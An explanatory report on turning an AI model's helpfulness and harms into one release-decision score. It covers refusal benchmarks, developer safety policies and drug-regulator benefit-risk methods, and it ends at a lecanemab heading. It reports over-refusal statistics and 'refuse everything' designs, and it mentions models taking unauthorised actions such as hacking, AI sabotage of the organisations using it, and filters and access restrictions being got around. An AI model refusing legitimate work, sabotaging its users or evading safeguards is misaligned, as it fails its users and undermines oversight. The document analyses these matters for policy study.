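# Combining helpfulness and harm into one deployment decision score for AI models

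## What a deployment decision score is meant to decide

A deployment decision score is a number that combines the good an AI model is likely to do with the harm it may cause, so that the company that built the model can decide whether to release it and to whom. These are mostly large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. The same model may help a hospital's engineers find security flaws in their software and help a criminal find the same flaws, and releasing it makes it available to both. The company has to judge whether the benefit justifies the harm, and a score would let it do so by arithmetic, from inputs that other people can inspect.

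### The decision

The developer chooses among three release options. It can hold, keeping the current model in service and the new one in-house. It can make a restricted release, with strong safeguards and access for vetted users only. Or it can make a full release, open to anyone who signs up.

All three occurred in the autumn of 2026. On 30 September Google gave its model Gemini 4 Argon to a small group of cybersecurity partners, as Mills (2026) reported in *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4*. Two weeks later it opened the model to everyone, which Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced in *Gemini 4 Argon*. At the end of November Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, delayed a release by six weeks and limited its own employees' use of the model. According to Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, Anthropic's chief executive thought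 that without better safeguards criminals were more likely to misuse the model, and the model was more likely to take unauthorised actions such as hacking. He did not rule out a longer delay. Some staff at Anthropic and OpenAI fear that certain models are too dangerous to release at all, as Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*.

A developer can also use more than one deployment option at once. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one underlying model offered under two names. Fable has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology and is open to everyone, while organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos. OpenAI has a similar arrangement for its models with strong hacking skills, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*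 (2026).

A developer usually makes more than one deployment decision about the same model. Anthropic spent 24 hours checking whether an early version of Claude Mythos Preview might damage the company's own systems before letting staff use it widely. In-house use began on 24 February 2026. Testing then showed that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers on its own, and Anthropic gave it only to a few partners, for cyber defence. The company's written safety policy did not require this restriction. Managers chose it by weighing the model's value to defenders against its value to attackers. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that little is known about how companies decide on internal use, although they often use their most advanced systems in-house first.

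The company sometimes shares the deployment decision with others. In June 2026, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 model to selected partners at the US government's request. OpenAI's chief executive told staff that officials would be "approving access customer by customer" (McNeal, 2026, *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*).

Some risk remains even if a developer holds a model back, because the old model stays in service and rivals release theirs. A deployment decision score can therefore count risk in two ways. Marginal risk is what a release adds to the existing risk, which includes the risk from other developers' models. Absolute risk is all the risk the model poses after safeguards, without subtracting the existing risk. If a competitor has already released an equally dangerous model, the marginal risk of releasing a second one may look small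 while its absolute risk is unchanged.

### Measuring help and harm

The simplest measure of helpfulness is task success, such as how many of the model's programs pass the tests for a set of programming problems. When there is no answer key, developers ask people to compare two answers to the same request and pick the better one. The Elo rating formula, borrowed from chess, turns many such choices into a score for each model. The gap between two models' scores corresponds to how often people prefer one to the other.

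Testers commonly measure harm by sending a model requests it ought to refuse and counting the harmful answers. In *HELM Safety*, Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues ran 24 models through five test sets covering violence, fraud, discrimination and other risks. Two AI models graded most of the answers, and the researchers averaged the results into one safety score between 0 and 1. The score depends heavily on how hard testers try to get harmful answers. When the team added automatically generated attack text to one set of harmful requests, scores on that set were 25.9 percent worse on average.

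A second kind of harm test assesses what a model could do for someone with bad intentions. One example is a virology exam on which OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists in their own specialities (cited in *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026). Exam results don't measure uplift, which is how much a model improves a person's ability to do something beyond what they could do with the tools they would otherwise use, such as a search engine and a textbook. Developers often report such evidence as a verdict. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to make a novel one.

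Over-refusal, a model's refusal of a legitimate request because it looks dangerous, falls between help and harm. A common example from the HELM tests is "How can I kill a docker process?", which is about stopping a computer program. The problem is modest in ordinary use. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives refusal rates on 100,000 real chat prompts of 2.3% for the model Beam, 2.7% for Nemotron 3 Ultra and 4.3% for GPT-OSS-120B, and some of those prompts may have deserved a refusal. Filters around a model cause similar losses. When Claude Fable 5 launched in June, its filters sent flagged queries to a weaker model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) puts this at under 5% of sessions and acknowledges that some of the requests were harmless.

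An Elo rating, a percentage of refusals and a verdict about weapons have no common unit, so anyone who wants to combine them into a single score has to choose a unit.

### Where "helpful and harmless" came from

The pairing of helpfulness and harm goes back to Anthropic's early research. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) described an AI system aligned with human values as one that is "helpful, honest, and harmless". A helpful assistant clearly attempts the task unless the task is harmful. An honest one gives accurate information and is open about its uncertainty. A harmless one avoids offence and discrimination and politely declines to help with dangerous acts.

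In an appendix, they asked whether helpfulness and harmlessness are really separate criteria. If being harmed is never in a person's interest, and failing to do what is in a person's interest always harms them, the two become one criterion. The team kept them separate because in practice it is easier to tell active harm from a withheld benefit. But the two criteria merge only when considering one person's interests at a time. If a user wants a bomb to use against others, redefining the terms won't make the user's interests match those of the others, and release decisions involve many such conflicts.

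The following year, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) focused on helpfulness and harm rather than honesty. The researchers collected two separate sets of human judgments. In one, raters asked for help with everyday text tasks and chose the more helpful answer. In the other, they tried to provoke the model and chose the more harmful answer. The researchers then trained preference models, which predict what raters will choose. A preference model trained mainly on one set did much worse than chance on the other. Training on a mixture largely fixed this, and larger models performed better on both sets at once.

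Helpfulness and harmlessness do conflict, though training can reduce the conflict. How to resolve what remains may depend on the setting. Huang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, would put harmlessness first in education and helpfulness first in creative work. A developer releasing a general-purpose model serves both settings at once. These early scores measured only the quality of single answers, but the developer also has to consider what happens when millions of people have the model.

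### Refusing everything and obeying everything

If a developer chose by harm score alone, the best possible model would be one that refuses everything. *Constitutional AI* (2022), another Anthropic paper, gives the example of an assistant that answers every question with "I don't know", which is harmless but completely useless. The group's earlier assistant had a milder version of this problem. Raters had rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests, and the assistant could stay evasive for the rest of a conversation after one objectionable question. Choosing by compliance alone would instead favor a model that obeys every request, including the request for the bomb.

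Real models come close to each end. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) tested 21 models that anyone can download, most of them small and much less capable than today's leading systems. The figures below come from a test set whose harmless requests resemble dangerous ones, so models refuse more often than in everyday chat. The first two rows describe imaginary models.

| Model | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests answered harmfully |
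|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 100% | 0% |
| Obeys everything | 0% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Falcon-3-7B | 9.47% | 0.00% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

Across all 21 models, refusal rate had almost no correlation with how often a model gave harmful answers (r = −0.032). Airavata did badly on both measures. Qwen does better than Airavata and Llama on both, so choosing it over them doesn't require a formula. The hard choices are among Qwen, Falcon and DeepSeek, where a model that is better on one measure is worse on the other. Release options tend to involve the same trade-off, since wider access usually brings both more benefit and more harm.

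Part of the remedy is to measure how well a model's refusals separate harmful requests from harmless ones. *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* (2026) does this with two quantities from signal detection theory, the statistics of telling signals from noise. Let *H* be the share of harmful requests the model refuses and *F* the share of harmless requests it refuses. Then *d′* increases as *H* rises further above *F*, while *c* measures the model's threshold for refusing. The model that refuses everything and the model that obeys everything differ only in *c*. Both have a *d′* of zero because *H* equals *F*, which means their refusals carry no information about whether a request is harmful.

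Weidener and colleagues used a simpler related score, Youden's *J*, which is *H* minus *F*. They wrote 47 sets of three similarly worded protein-design requests, one each for a benign, a borderline and a dangerous protein, and tested 19 leading models on them in May 2026. Strict refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6% on identical requests. Grok 4.20 discriminated best but ranked only seventh by refusal rate. Claude Opus 4.7's *J* was 65% lower than that of earlier versions, and it was no better at catching the dangerous requests.

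*J* already combines helpfulness and harm into one score. Refusing one more of every hundred harmful requests raises it exactly as much as answering one more of every hundred harmless requests. Few people would accept that equal weighting without an argument when the harmful requests concern pathogens.

### Three ways to combine them

Any method starts with a list of criteria for comparing the release options. Each criterion is a single kind of benefit or harm. An effects table lists each criterion's unit, its estimated size under each option, and the uncertainty of that estimate.

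The first method is a benefit-harm ratio, which divides a measure of benefit by a measure of harm. The developer picks the option with the highest ratio or releases anything above some minimum. The ratio is easy to explain, but it fails for a model like Falcon, whose measured harm is zero, and it has subtler faults.

The second is to add and subtract. This takes an exchange rate: how much benefit one is willing to give up to avoid one unit of harm. Net benefit is then

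$$\text{net benefit} = B - kH,$$

where *B* is the benefit, *H* now stands for the amount of harm and *k* is the exchange rate. With many criteria the same idea becomes a weighted score, the sum of an option's scores on all criteria, each multiplied by a weight. The usual choice is a swing weight, which says how much it matters to move a criterion from the worst to the best end of its stated range. "Safety matters twice as much as usefulness" is no weight at all until someone says how much safety and how much usefulness.

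The exchange rate between harmful answers and over-refusal can change which model in the table is chosen, but even a large change in the rate may make no difference. Suppose one percentage point of harmful answers counts as much as *k* points of over-refusal. Qwen then beats both DeepSeek and Falcon for every *k* between about 0.02 and 54, so two people could differ a thousandfold in the weight they give harm and still choose the same model. Above 54 Falcon wins, and someone concerned about weapons may well choose a *k* that high.

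Ratios and weighted sums are both compensatory rules, under which enough benefit can make up for any harm. In the same way, a low enough rent can make up for a long commute when people choose a flat. But a person in a wheelchair will not take a fourth-floor flat without a lift at any rent.

The third method starts with a hard limit, a level of harm that rules out an option whatever its benefits. The developer then weighs only the options that pass. A limit of 1% on harmful answers would rule out DeepSeek and leave Qwen and Falcon to be compared on over-refusal. Researchers sometimes set the limit on over-refusal instead. *C-ΔΘ* (2026), which compares techniques for making models refuse selected kinds of request, treats any technique that causes more than 10% over-refusal as unfit for deployment, however many harmful requests it stops.

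Established risk management includes ways to trade off risks, such as weighted sums and a principle that accepts a new risk if equal or greater reductions elsewhere offset it. It also recognises intolerable risks that nothing can justify. For advanced AI, Ziosi and colleagues find it unclear whether one unacceptable risk should make the whole model unacceptable.

### Why one number, and why drugs

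Much of the appeal of a single score is consistency. Ziosi and colleagues describe companies that test for similar dangers but respond differently when a model crosses a threshold. Some stop, while others add a prescribed set of safeguards. Using one formula for every model would at least treat similar cases the same way. It would also be quick, which matters when a model goes from a few partners to the general public in two weeks.

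A score also leaves a record that outsiders can check. If the developer writes down the estimates and weights, a critic can change one that seems wrong and see whether the decision changes. Subjective impressions are hard for outsiders to check, and Anthropic admits that its judgments of what Mythos Preview can do rely on them more and more, because many of the tests with clear scores are now too easy for the model. The danger of a score, which Ziosi and colleagues also raise, is that it hides uncertainty and looks more exact than its inputs.

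Drug approval is a natural precedent. Regulators also approve products that help many people and badly hurt a few, before anyone has seen the rarest side effects. They can refuse a drug, approve it for certain patients under certain conditions, or approve it broadly, and they have argued for decades about whether formal scoring improves such decisions. The comparison is loose because a drug's side effects fall mostly on the patients who take it, whereas one person's use of a model can harm others. Drug companies also have to convince an outside authority, while AI developers have so far mostly decided for themselves whether to release a model.

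## How AI developers weigh benefits against risks today

AI developers take many measurements before a release, but none of the policies covered here combines them into a numerical score. Staff test a model and summarize the results in words such as "low" or "high", and managers decide whether to release it. Anthropic comes closest to formally weighing benefits, because its policy requires it to explain publicly whether the benefits justify the risks. The policies of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and the European Union's code for AI companies, mainly concern whether the risk is acceptable.

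### Anthropic's policy

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks from advanced AI. The first version, from September 2023, relied on hard limits that applied regardless of a model's usefulness. It set out capability levels and the safeguards each required. Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level, as the research centre GovAI recounts in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

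Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now at version 3.4, replaced this approach on 24 February 2026. Anthropic's reason is that the level of catastrophic risk depends on several developers at once. It argues that if one pauses while others continue without strong safeguards, the least careful developers set the pace and the careful one can no longer do useful safety research. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation has not yet arisen. It now publishes recommendations for the whole industry but doesn't promise to follow them if other developers don't.

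Those recommendations don't take benefits into account. For example, if a model could significantly help people with basic technical training make a known biological weapon, its developer should argue convincingly that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe.

Anthropic weighs benefits against risks in its Risk Report, which it promises to publish every three to six months. Staff assess the absolute risk from each threat, then judge the overall risk. Anthropic must also make a "risk-benefit determination", explaining whether it believes the benefits justify the risks, and if so why. The rule is therefore compensatory, meaning that benefits can offset risks, but the policy doesn't specify which benefits count, how to measure them, or how much benefit offsets a given risk.

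Anthropic's policy uses numbers to define some dangerous capabilities. For example, Anthropic would consider AI research dramatically accelerated if AI progress ran at double its earlier pace and automation was plausibly a substantial cause. The policy has no comparable number for how much benefit would justify a given risk.

The timetable also makes the determination less useful for release decisions. When Anthropic publicly deploys a model that is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, it must publish an analysis of that model's risks. But it can wait until the next Risk Report to weigh those risks against the benefits, and by then the model may have been in public use for months.

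If the industry's absolute risk is high and Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by its own low marginal risk, it must compare its models and safeguards with competitors' and explain how the comparison affected its decision. It must also describe the benefits of continuing and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. It promises to acknowledge a significant absolute risk even when its marginal contribution is small.

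Developers have good reason to measure both absolute risk and the risk a release adds. Suppose three companies already sell models that could help an amateur make a weapon. A fourth company can truthfully say that its own release adds little risk, but so can each of the other three. If they all act on that reasoning, none of them holds back and the danger remains. Absolute risk accounts for this total danger, but a company that considered only absolute risk might withhold a useful model when doing so would protect almost nobody.

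The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, approve each report and make the final decision on deployment. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of the directors. The board and the Trust must also explicitly approve the report when marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what other developers' models already pose, plays "a major role" in a decision to go ahead. The policy doesn't specify who decides whether the role is major.

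Some hard limits remain for models that can automate AI research. If Anthropic is clearly ahead with such a model, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument, Anthropic will delay until its own precautions are at least as good. Benefits can't justify an exception to either limit, but both limits depend on what competitors do.

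Anthropic has revised the policy four times since February. Version 3.1 made explicit that Anthropic may pause even when the policy doesn't require it to, and version 3.2 let the Trust request outside reviews. Versions 3.3 and 3.4 mainly changed capability thresholds and reporting rules. The changelog records no change to the risk-benefit determination. Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4 as current on 2 December.

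### The February 2026 determination

Anthropic first applied the new rule in its February *Risk Report* (2026). The report covered four kinds of catastrophe and focused mostly on Claude Opus 4.6, then the company's most capable model.

| Threat | Anthropic's rating |
|---|---|
| AI systems sabotaging the organisations that use them | Very low but not negligible |
| Automated research accelerating dangerous fields | Very low |
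| Production of known chemical or biological weapons | Very low but not negligible |
| Production of novel chemical or biological weapons | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

Anthropic says in a footnote that its staff sometimes roughly estimate expected damage by multiplying the probability of a harm by its size, and at other times reason informally. It published no total. It based its rating on automated research mainly on a survey of 16 employees, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

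Anthropic concludes in a few lines that its development and deployment so far "pass a societal cost-benefit test" because the risks are low. The benefit it cites is that this work keeps the company in a position to do potentially beneficial things.

Most of those things depend on Anthropic being a leading developer. In that position, it can develop safety practices that are cheap enough for competitors to copy, and it has more credibility when it advises governments or publishes what its models can do. Its examples include techniques for finding misbehaviour in models, advice on export controls and support for a Californian AI safety law. Only a few examples concern users directly. Nonprofits get discounts of 70 to 75 percent, and more than 10,000 scientists had used its tools for searching scientific literature in the previous 28 days. These figures show that people use the product but don't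 measure how much it helped them.

Anthropic explains that it counted only benefits beyond those of the industry as a whole. This makes sense because if Claude disappeared tomorrow, many users would switch to another company's model and most of their everyday benefit would remain. They would lose whatever Anthropic does differently. A fair score would need to pair this marginal benefit with marginal risk. Subtracting absolute risk from marginal benefit would make a release look worse than it is, while subtracting marginal risk from the total benefit to users would make it look better than it is.

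The February report also defines "absolute" risk slightly differently from the policy. The policy means the risk left after Anthropic's safeguards, while the report means the risk the whole industry would impose if every developer had models and practices like Anthropic's. A careful company with a modest market share could get quite different risk estimates under the two definitions.

Better evidence on users exists. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) describes how the World Health Organization's Africa office used Claude during an Ebola outbreak. The office now writes its situation report in under an hour, which used to take up to a full day. Security workers also used Claude to find more than 33,000 serious flaws in widely used software. An analyst could put either result into an effects table, but would still need to ask what the same people could have done with another tool.

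Anthropic's position at the frontier may also speed up competitors with weaker safeguards, by demonstrating what is possible and attracting investment. Anthropic says it isn't obvious whether faster AI development raises or lowers overall risk, and calls this a meaningful caveat to its low ratings. Its frontier position therefore accounts for most of the stated benefit and part of the possible harm, but Anthropic quantifies neither.

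The larger problem for release decisions is that the February determination covers the company's development and deployment as a whole, although the policy calls for assessments of each model in scope, with similar models grouped together. Even someone who fully accepts the determination can't tell from it whether a restricted release of Opus 4.6 would have been better than a full one. It also offers little guidance for harder cases, because a small benefit is enough when the risk is very low. Anthropic expects the benefits section to matter more if risks rise.

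### The August 2026 determination

The risks had risen by the time of Anthropic's next report, the August *Risk Report* (2026), which is much more detailed and presents an argument about misaligned AI in eight numbered claims. Anthropic's determination hardly changed, and it again found that its models pass a "societal cost-benefit test", according to a news item on Webull, an investment platform.

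Anthropic reached this verdict after raising its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low". The report containing the verdict also disclosed eleven months of contractor conversations without bioweapon filters, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The verdict could still be consistent with the higher rating, since the benefits could have far exceeded the risks in February and still exceeded them in August. But Anthropic never said how large the benefits were, so an outsider can't tell how much further the ratings would have to rise before the company failed its own test.

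In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator thezvi reviews the list of benefits, which includes the restricted release of Mythos Preview, Anthropic's refusal to let customers use Claude for certain kinds of surveillance and autonomous weapons, its support for safety laws, and its research on the character of its models. As in February, the benefits are mostly about Anthropic's conduct as a company. thezvi sees some merit in several of them but objects that Anthropic can't be objective about whether its own work is worthwhile, and adds that a lot depends on how it will act in future.

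More numbers are available for harms than for benefits. Anthropic calculates that a 1 percent annual chance of an event as damaging as COVID-19 could mean hundreds of billions of dollars in expected damage. One could subtract a figure like that from a benefit measured in dollars, but thezvi describes benefits without giving dollar figures.

Outsiders check little of this weighing. According to thezvi, the Trust had not asked for an external review of the August report. The review by METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, covered only misalignment. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication.

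The August report also revealed Model 2, an internal system somewhat more capable than Anthropic's best released model. Anthropic had no plans to release it. In Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company describes Model 2 as one of many exploratory versions it trains without intending to release. A developer can therefore hold a model back as a routine product choice, without weighing the public benefit of releasing it.

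### Where other frameworks stop counting benefits

Other large developers' 2025 frameworks rely more on thresholds. OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* covers severe harm from biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model reaches the "High" level if it could amplify existing routes to such harm, and OpenAI then requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before release. A model reaches the "Critical" level if it could open entirely new routes, and OpenAI then requires safeguards during development too.

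Under OpenAI's rules, a model's benefits can't take the place of safeguards. An internal safety group recommends whether the safeguards are good enough, and OpenAI's leadership decides. If another company releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements, but it must first announce the change and judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

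Axios reported that in August 2026 OpenAI was slowing the release of a model called Astra because it couldn't rule out critical cyber capabilities. If OpenAI had used a weighted score instead of a threshold, great usefulness to programmers might have outweighed that doubt.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025) defines "critical capability levels" at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Once a model reaches one, staff write a safety case, a structured argument that they have reduced the risk to an acceptable level. An internal governance body must accept the safety case before the model launches externally. The published test concerns risk and doesn't specify any amount of benefit that would excuse a weak safety case.

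Meta weighs benefits more explicitly in its *Frontier AI Framework* of February 2025, but only for models below its critical threshold. A model is critical if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario and Meta can't mitigate the risk in the planned deployment. Meta then stops development, however useful the model is. A model that gives significant help towards such a scenario without enabling it is high risk, and Meta keeps it in-house until safeguards reduce the risk to moderate. The word "uniquely" makes the critical threshold a test of marginal risk, because a model that enables only what existing tools already enable doesn't cross it.

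The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published in July 2025, is voluntary, and developers can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter covers the most capable models and large-scale risks such as weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Signatories define their own levels of risk, measured mainly by what a model can do, and explain which levels they accept. They add a safety margin for uncertainty. They may go ahead with a model only if they find each risk, and the overall risk, acceptable. Otherwise they must restrict the model, withhold or withdraw it, or reduce the risk and assess it again.

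| Framework | Can benefits offset risk? | Where benefits stop counting |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Yes, if the company explains why | No general level; hard limits for models that automate AI research, depending on competitors |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Not in place of required safeguards | High capability |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Not in place of an adequate safety case | Any critical capability level |
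| Meta, February 2025 | Yes, below the critical threshold | Critical risk |
| EU Code, July 2025 | No separate step for it | Any risk the signatory finds unacceptable |

The contrast is less sharp in practice than in the table. "Sufficiently" and "acceptable" are judgments, and a manager who is excited about a model may accept its remaining risk more readily than a sceptical colleague would. Benefits can then affect the decision without appearing in the record. A developer that already uses thresholds could still use a score for the models that pass them, because these frameworks offer little guidance on choosing between a restricted and a full release.

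### Claude Mythos Preview and Fable 5

In April 2026, Anthropic restricted the release of Claude Mythos Preview, although its policy did not require it to. The company considered the model its best-aligned yet by a significant margin, according to a passage quoted in *Excerpts and notes on Mythos model card*. It also thought the model probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any it had released, because of the model's capabilities. In a separate assessment, Anthropic rated that risk "very low, but higher than for previous models".

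The deciding evidence was about hacking. The previous model, Opus 4.6, could turn flaws it found in the Firefox browser into working attacks about 1 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for Mythos Preview, according to *How scary is Claude Mythos*. Mythos Preview also found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, video software that almost every device uses, in a line of code that automated tools had checked millions of times. It was the first model to complete a simulated attack on an entire corporate network, which would take a human expert days.

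The four threats in Anthropic's February Risk Report do not include cyberattacks. Anthropic assesses those under a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, according to its *Voluntary commitments*. thezvi understands the argument that cyberattacks may not be catastrophic enough to belong with the other threats, but still finds it odd to leave them out. The omission matters to anyone trying to learn from Anthropic's risk-benefit determination, because the determination does not cover the harm that most influenced the company's best-known release decision.

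On 7 April Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, its partner programme for Mythos Preview. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* calls the company's steps to prepare the world for the model unusual. The partners would use the model to attack their own software and fix the flaws they found before criminals had a comparable tool.

Here one ability produces both the benefit and the harm. Withholding the model would have protected a hospital from this tool but left the flaws in its software unrepaired. Full release would have started a race between the hospital's security team and criminals. By choosing who got access first, Anthropic could give defenders much of the benefit with less of the harm, though this left out defenders who weren't partners. The advantage was also temporary, since competitors might soon release similar models.

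Anthropic then widened access in two steps. On 2 June it extended Glasswing to about 150 new organisations in more than fifteen countries, according to an archived copy of its home page (Anthropic, 2026). Later that month it released a new model and split access to it, citing the model's powerful capabilities. The general public got Claude Fable 5, which has strong filters, and approved users got Claude Mythos 5.

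The new release, two months later, was broadly as capable as Mythos Preview, but Anthropic considered general access acceptable because of the safeguards around it. This fits an argument that its chief executive, Amodei, made in November, when the company paused the general release of new advanced models, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei criticises people who ask whether AI's benefits are worth its risks as if the risks were fixed. He argues that developers can change the risks, so they also have to ask how to build AI. A deployment score can account for this if it compares different ways of releasing a model, but not if it gives the model a single score regardless of how it is released.

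The summary of the system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 first described the alignment risk as "low". On 25 June Anthropic corrected this to "very low" to match a later section. A reader trying to convert these ratings into numbers could not have known how much difference the correction made.

Critics doubted that the safeguards were as strong as the decision assumed. Restricted access had already leaked once, when a few contractors obtained a key that gave them unrestricted conversations with Mythos Preview. Anthropic reviewed the logs and judged the risk low. thezvi accepts that the contractors probably didn't use the access to make weapons but worries that someone could have used it to train a copy of the model. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, also seemed much better than Anthropic's other testers at getting around the company's filters. thezvi doubts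 that even the institute has found the limit of what attackers can do.

thezvi also sees a contradiction in how Anthropic handled biology. The tests of Mythos 5 appeared to show considerable uplift, which Anthropic partly discounted because the model had poor strategic judgment. Yet the company also put very strict filters on biological topics. If the danger really was small, those filters cost legitimate researchers a lot for little protection, and if it was large, the rating was too low. Uncertainty could justify both the low rating and the strict filters, but then a score would have to include the uncertainty as well as the best estimate.

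The broadest objection is that companies treat their thresholds as flexible. thezvi thinks Anthropic's and OpenAI's release decisions so far look good, but no longer takes their thresholds literally. thezvi expects a company to change a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and says a company will probably restrict a model that looks dangerous even if it hasn't crossed one, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. thezvi would rather companies kept to their thresholds even when they think a particular case shouldn't count, because they will be tempted to find excuses when they are in a hurry to release a model.

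## How drug regulators set out benefits and risks

Drug regulators, like AI developers, usually decide by judgment rather than by formula. But they first write down each important benefit and harm, and how sure they are of it, in a standard form that outsiders can read. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses a framework of four rows and two columns. The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which assesses drugs for the European Union, uses an effects table. Neither form produces a score, although large drug companies asked the FDA for one for more than a decade.

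### The FDA's framework

US law requires a drug to be safe and effective but doesn't define "safe". Almost every drug harms somebody, so the FDA counts a drug as safe if its benefits outweigh its risks. In 2012 Congress told the agency to adopt a structured way of making that comparison. The current rules are in the FDA's *Benefit-Risk Assessment for New Drug and Biological Products* (2023). Sara Eggers, who used to direct the agency's decision-support staff, explains them for outsiders in Technology and Society's *Benefit–Risk Assessment in the Regulation of Pharmaceuticals* (2026).

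Each row of the framework has two cells. Reviewers put the evidence and its uncertainties in one, and their conclusions and reasons in the other. Eggers considers this separation of facts from judgments an important feature. It lets a reader accept the trial results and still disagree with the reviewers' conclusions.

The top row is the analysis of the condition. Reviewers describe who has the disease, how it progresses and how it affects patients' lives. Some of this may be uncertain, especially for rare diseases that few people have studied. The reviewers then judge how serious the condition is for the patients who would take the drug.

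The next row covers current treatment options. The evidence is how well existing treatments work and how well patients tolerate them, including drugs that doctors prescribe for unapproved uses, and the conclusion is how badly patients need something new. Eggers's example is ibalizumab, which the FDA approved in March 2018 for adults with HIV that resists multiple drugs. Most people with HIV have many good treatments, but these patients didn't, so the FDA accepted more uncertainty about ibalizumab than it generally would for an HIV drug with a wider market.

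In the benefit row, reviewers record how large the drug's effect was in trials, how precisely the trials measured it and how long it lasted. A modest average effect can include a few patients who did very well. Reviewers may not know whether the effect continues after the trial ends, or whether it holds for patients who are older or sicker than the volunteers. They must also judge whether the benefit matters to patients, which a statistically significant result doesn't guarantee.

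The last row combines risk and risk management. Reviewers list the side effects, how severe and common they are, whether they are reversible, and how likely the drug is to have caused them. They also consider misuse, and what could go wrong once ordinary doctors prescribe the drug with less monitoring than in a trial. Then they decide whether warnings or other precautions would make the risk acceptable. The two topics used to have separate rows, but the FDA merged them because they are "intricately linked", according to its *Benefit-Risk Assessment in Drug Regulatory Decision-Making* (2018). For example, one acne medicine can harm a fetus, so how dangerous it is depends on whether female patients take the monthly pregnancy test that the FDA requires them to have in a medical setting.

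A summary then brings the rows together. Reviewers consider, for instance, whether the harm is immediate but the benefit takes years, and whether patients can tell early on that the drug isn't working and stop taking it. They tolerate less risk if the patients are healthy or already have good treatments.

Experts from ten or more disciplines review a drug and rerun the company's analyses. One senior official usually makes the decision, typically within 6 to 12 months. Reviewers complete the framework near the end, so it partly serves to explain a decision they have almost reached. Participants at an FDA-funded workshop thought reviewers should use it throughout the review to guide their thinking, according to the Duke-Margolis Center for Health Policy's *Advancing Structured Benefit-Risk Assessment in FDA Review* (2017).

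### The EMA's eight steps

The EMA's *Benefit-risk methodology project Work package 4 report* (2012) adapts a general method for making decisions called PrOACT-URL. The name is an acronym of its eight steps:

1. **Problem.** Describe the drug, the disease and the decision, including who has to make it.
2. **Objectives.** State the purpose of the decision and choose the criteria.
3. **Alternatives.** List the options, such as approving the drug, refusing it or restricting it to certain patients, and what to compare it with.
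4. **Consequences.** Record how each option performs on each criterion in an effects table.
5. **Trade-offs.** Judge the balance between the good and bad effects.
6. **Uncertainty.** Consider how much doubts about the evidence change that balance.
7. **Risk tolerance.** Decide how much risk is acceptable for this particular drug, which may be more if patients have no other treatment.
8. **Linked decisions.** Check the decision against similar past ones, and consider what precedent it sets.

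Regulators judge the trade-offs before they adjust for uncertainty. If they follow this order and record both results, a company whose drug fails can tell whether the drug's effects were too weak or the evidence was too limited. Another trial can solve only the second problem. The last step addresses consistency, which is also one of the main reasons to use a score.

To build an effects table, assessors include only the effects that could change the overall balance of benefits and risks. They define each effect clearly enough for a non-expert and give its unit and the best and worst values that could realistically occur. The range matters because an improvement of three points means more on a 10-point scale than on a 100-point scale. Then they fill in the data for every option and note the remaining uncertainties. The EMA's project team thought the table would be enough for many drugs and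 recommended adding a full weighted score mainly for difficult or contentious cases.

### A real effects table: lecanemab

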